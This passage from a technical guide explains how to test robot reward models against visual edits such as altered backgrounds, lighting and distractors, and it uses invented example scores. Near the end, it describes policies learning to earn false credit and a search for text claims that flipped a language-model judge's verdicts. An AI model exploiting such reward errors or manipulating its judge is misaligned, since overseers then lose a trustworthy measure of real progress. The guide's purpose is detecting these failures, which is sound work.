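A published test of *RARM* (2026) resembles the one-frame edit. RARM estimates progress by matching short clips of a robot's attempt to a single successful demonstration. The researchers altered the frames of one successful clothes-folding attempt, but not the demonstration, separately testing glare, a green tint, a black box over part of the image and a warp that imitated a tilted camera. The estimated progress stayed close to a steadily rising line each time. This is encouraging, but an estimate that simply rose with time would look the same, so applying the edits to a failed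 attempt would be a stronger test.

*Robo-Dopamine 2.0* trains its reward model partly on pairs of an image and an edited copy, with the change labelled zero. On test recordings edited without changing the task's state, such as by replacing the background or partially occluding the scene, the model's progress estimates had a rank correlation of 0.906 with the true order. Adding images from the episode's history raised this to 0.958.

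The improvement may overstate how well the model handles edited scenes. In this test, the history images came from the unedited recording and matched the edited frames in time, so they could reveal how far the task had progressed. In real use, the history would show the same altered scene as the current image. Rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of the errors, so it can't show how much false credit an edit produces.

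### Swapping or removing the earlier frame

For test 5, the replacement for the earlier frame should come from the same kitchen and show the drawer in a different, known position. If the drawer goes from shut to half open in the original pair, a replacement that shows it half open should reduce the score to zero. A replacement that shows the drawer shut should leave the score unchanged, so it can't distinguish a good comparator from one that ignores the earlier frame.

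A frame from another kitchen is less informative. If the score changes, the model may have compared the drawers or reacted to the new cabinets. When evaluating Robo-Dopamine on short clips, *ProcVLM* (2026) used a blank image as the start frame, and an engineer could do the same as a quick check. But the score may change simply because a blank image is unlike the comparator's training data.

Correct context should make the model more accurate, not just change its output. *ProgressCompass* (2026) tested progress models on tasks they could judge only with the right context, and supplying that context cut each model's error by 77% to 82%. A similar test for the drawer would give the model either the correct first frame or a misleading one and compare its errors in the two cases.

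The single-image control in test 6 shows whether the edits were strong enough to change a score. If the control's score barely changes, the encoder may already ignore the edits, and a stable two-frame score is no evidence that comparing frames helped. When the two-frame score is the difference between two single-image scores, the control is the later image's score before subtraction. A learned comparator needs a separately trained control with the same encoder and training recordings. The dummy-reference version described earlier can rule out the comparator's larger size as the source of any advantage.

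### Making the edits

A simulator gives the most exact edits because it can render a recorded moment again with different colours while every object stays in place. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) changes the colours, camera position and background of standard simulated control tasks without changing the physics. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a benchmark for robot policies, edits the files that describe each scene, and can turn a painted wall into brick or add objects from a set of 416. Re-rendering also redraws shadows where the simulator supports them. However, a reward model that passes the test on simulated images may still fail on camera images.

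With real footage, a segmentation model can outline the robot, the drawer and anything else relevant to the instruction. Compositing software then places these over a new background. *Improving Robotic Manipulation Robustness via NICE Scene Surgery* (2025) edits scenes in real demonstrations to produce more varied training data. Engineers can also use edited scenes to test a reward model.

An image-generation model can make similar edits from a written prompt. *World-Gymnast* (2026) prompts the model to add distracting objects without moving or changing anything already in the scene, while keeping the robot visible and the task possible. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* gives the model up to 13 other frames from the same episode and camera to help it identify the target. It also prompts the model to keep the robot's pose and the image's exposure, sharpness, noise and compression unchanged.

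*Robo-Dopamine 2.0* submits each frame as a separate request. In test 3, two requests for a brick wall may produce slightly different walls, so the background could change between frames when it should stay the same. With a fixed camera, it is safer to generate the wall once and composite it behind the foreground of both frames.

Edits can also leave a hard outline around the gripper, remove a shadow or make one region unnaturally smooth. A neutral edit helps to measure the effect of these artefacts. With compositing, the engineer can cut out the foreground and paste it back over its original background. If this changes the score nearly as much as the brick wall does, the test has mostly measured the effect of editing the image, rather than the effect of the new background.

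Physically changing the scene avoids editing artefacts. *RoboSnap* (2026) changes one thing at a time, for example by turning off the room light, covering the table with a cloth or adding cubes and fruit, so that researchers can attribute any effect to that change. *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026) adds a bulb that casts extra shadows across the workspace, shadows that a pasted background would not reproduce.

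These two projects tested robot policies, where samples are often small because every trial requires a new attempt. *Ego Guidance* (2026) ran ten trials per task and condition. With distractors on the table, its model moved a cucumber successfully in five trials and a rival model did so in four. Ten trials are too few to show which model is better, and the same limit applies to LOReL's ten trials per task.

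A reward model is cheaper to test because it needs only images. An engineer can fix the camera, photograph a shut drawer in daylight and under a lamp, then open the drawer and photograph it under both lights again. These four photographs cover several tests:

| Earlier photograph | Later photograph | What the pair tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shut, daylight | Open, daylight | The ordinary score for opening the drawer |
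| Shut, lamp | Open, lamp | The same change in both frames |
| Shut, daylight | Open, lamp | Whether changing light distorts real progress |
| Shut, daylight | Shut, lamp | Whether changing light earns false credit |
| Open, daylight | Shut, daylight | The reversed pair |

The engineer should repeat this in several kitchens, including some with the robot's arm in view.

### Fixed and moving backgrounds

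Visual reinforcement learning benchmarks already include distractors, but a two-frame scorer needs separate results for those that stay fixed and those that move. Stone and colleagues provide both kinds of distractor. In their *static* setting, the background, colours and camera position change only between episodes. In the *dynamic* setting, they change smoothly during an episode. For example, the static background is a single video frame, while the dynamic background is a video played forwards and backwards without cuts.

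When Stone and colleagues trained policies without distractions and then added them, whether the distractions were static or dynamic seemed to make no difference. It could matter a great deal for a two-frame scorer, because a static background appears in both frames and a dynamic one may not. Averaging over both settings could hide that a model does well on one and badly on the other.

The strength of a distractor matters too. The best policies lost half their score when a new background made up less than 10% of a blend with the original. Colour changes had the same effect only at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. A test at just one strength may be too weak to affect any model or so strong that every model fails, so it is better to increase the strength in steps.

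Not every benchmark setting fairly tests whether a reward model ignores irrelevant appearance. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) has 22 static and 20 dynamic perturbations, but one of the static ones hides 72% of the target object, so a reward model that fails there may lack the information it needs. *MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, 2024) defines a pixel as a distraction if changing its value would leave the best action and its expected reward the same. By this definition, a drawer's colour is a distraction for "open the drawer" but not for "open the red drawer".

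Grooten and colleagues also built a physical test in which a robot arm moves its camera towards a red dot on a monitor while videos play behind the dot. The reward counts red pixels in the camera image, giving more weight to those near the centre. It scores one image at a time, and a red car in the video could wrongly raise the score.

A moving background is harder to ignore when it resembles the task. *Information Prioritization through Empowerment in Visual Model-Based RL* (Bharadhwaj, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2022) used background videos that changed every 50 steps, some of them recordings of a robot like the one being controlled. In the kitchen, an engineer could put a screen behind the robot and play a video of another arm opening a drawer while the real drawer stays shut. If the score rises, the model is rewarding the movement on the screen.

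The effect of switching the background every 50 steps depends on the reference frame. If a scorer uses the episode's first frame, the background differs in every comparison after the first switch. With the previous frame as the reference, the background differs only at each switch, but the scorer can give false credit each time.

### Comparing the effect with the gap between success and failure

A movement of 0.02 in the score is negligible for one model and large for another. To put it on a useful scale, the engineer can divide it by the difference between the average scores of successes and failures:

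share of the gap = size of the score's movement / (average success − average failure)

Suppose a two-frame scorer gives successful attempts an average score of 0.40 and failures 0.05, a gap of 0.35. An edit replaces white cabinets in daylight with oak cabinets under a lamp. The table shows invented results for this scorer and for a single-image control with a gap of 0.30.

| Edit | Two-frame movement | Share of its gap | Single-image movement | Share of its gap |
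|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both frames | 0.02 | 6% | 0.24 | 80% |
| Later frame only | 0.30 | 86% | 0.24 | 80% |

The control has the same result in both rows because it receives only the later frame. Adding the earlier frame reduces the effect of a fixed background from 80% of the gap to 6%, but doesn't help when the background and lighting change between the frames. If the one-frame edit raises the score, an average failure's score goes from 0.05 to 0.35, almost the same as a success's.

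This model is suitable for rooms like those in the test, as long as each room stays the same during an attempt. It isn't suitable under changing light, so the engineer has to either control the light or retrain the model and test it again.

A signed average can hide large errors. If an edit raises half the scores by 0.30 and lowers the other half by 0.30, the average is zero. The engineer should therefore average the sizes of the changes and also report the worst background. Frames from the same episode aren't independent evidence. Zhao and Yang calculate their margins of error by resampling whole episodes, and a test of backgrounds should likewise treat each background as a unit. With 20 backgrounds, an average change of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.06, the true average could plausibly be as high as 0.05, or 14% of the gap.

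The successes and failures used to measure the gap must be recorded under the same conditions. Otherwise the gap includes some of the scene's influence, which makes the edits look less harmful than they are. The acceptable percentage also depends on how the scores are used. A success threshold may still work with false credit of 20% of the gap, but a robot in training may learn an easy way to earn that credit instead of attempting the difficult drawer task, as the wrong-object failures in *CRITICHACK* suggest.

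### Repeating the tests after training

The first round of tests uses recordings made before the policy learned from the reward. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, including behaviour that scores highly by mistake, so an error that was rare in those recordings can become the policy's usual result. If each of 100 behaviours independently has a 2% chance of being scored far too high, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them will be.

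Zhao and Yang ran a small search of this kind with text. Another model wrote eight claims of success for each task without seeing the images. For each falling interval, they chose the first claim that made the judge answer "rising", then asked again to check that the change held. The chosen claims overturned 37 of Qwen's 73 reversal-consistent verdicts, compared with 7 for unrelated log lines chosen in the same way. They had no detectable effect on Gemini. Zhao and Yang warn that rewarding a policy with such a judge would push it towards claims that pass. A robot could similarly learn to place its arm where its shadow raises the score, even if the reward model had passed every test with a lamp.

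A reward can also fail in training without the policy exploiting it. In *RARM*'s experiments, a two-armed robot learned to pass a container from one arm to the other. After 90 practice episodes, it succeeded in 5 of 30 trials with Robometer's reward and 14 of 30 with only a success-or-failure signal. *RARM* attributes Robometer's poor result to unreliable progress estimates.

After training, the engineer should record new attempts by the policy and use the drawer's sensor to check which succeeded. They can then recalculate the gap, repeat the edits on the new frames and watch the highest-scoring failures. If the average reward has risen but the drawer opens no more often, the policy has probably found a source of false credit. The engineer can add those failures to the reward model's training data, but the next tests need recordings and rooms that the updated model hasn't seen.
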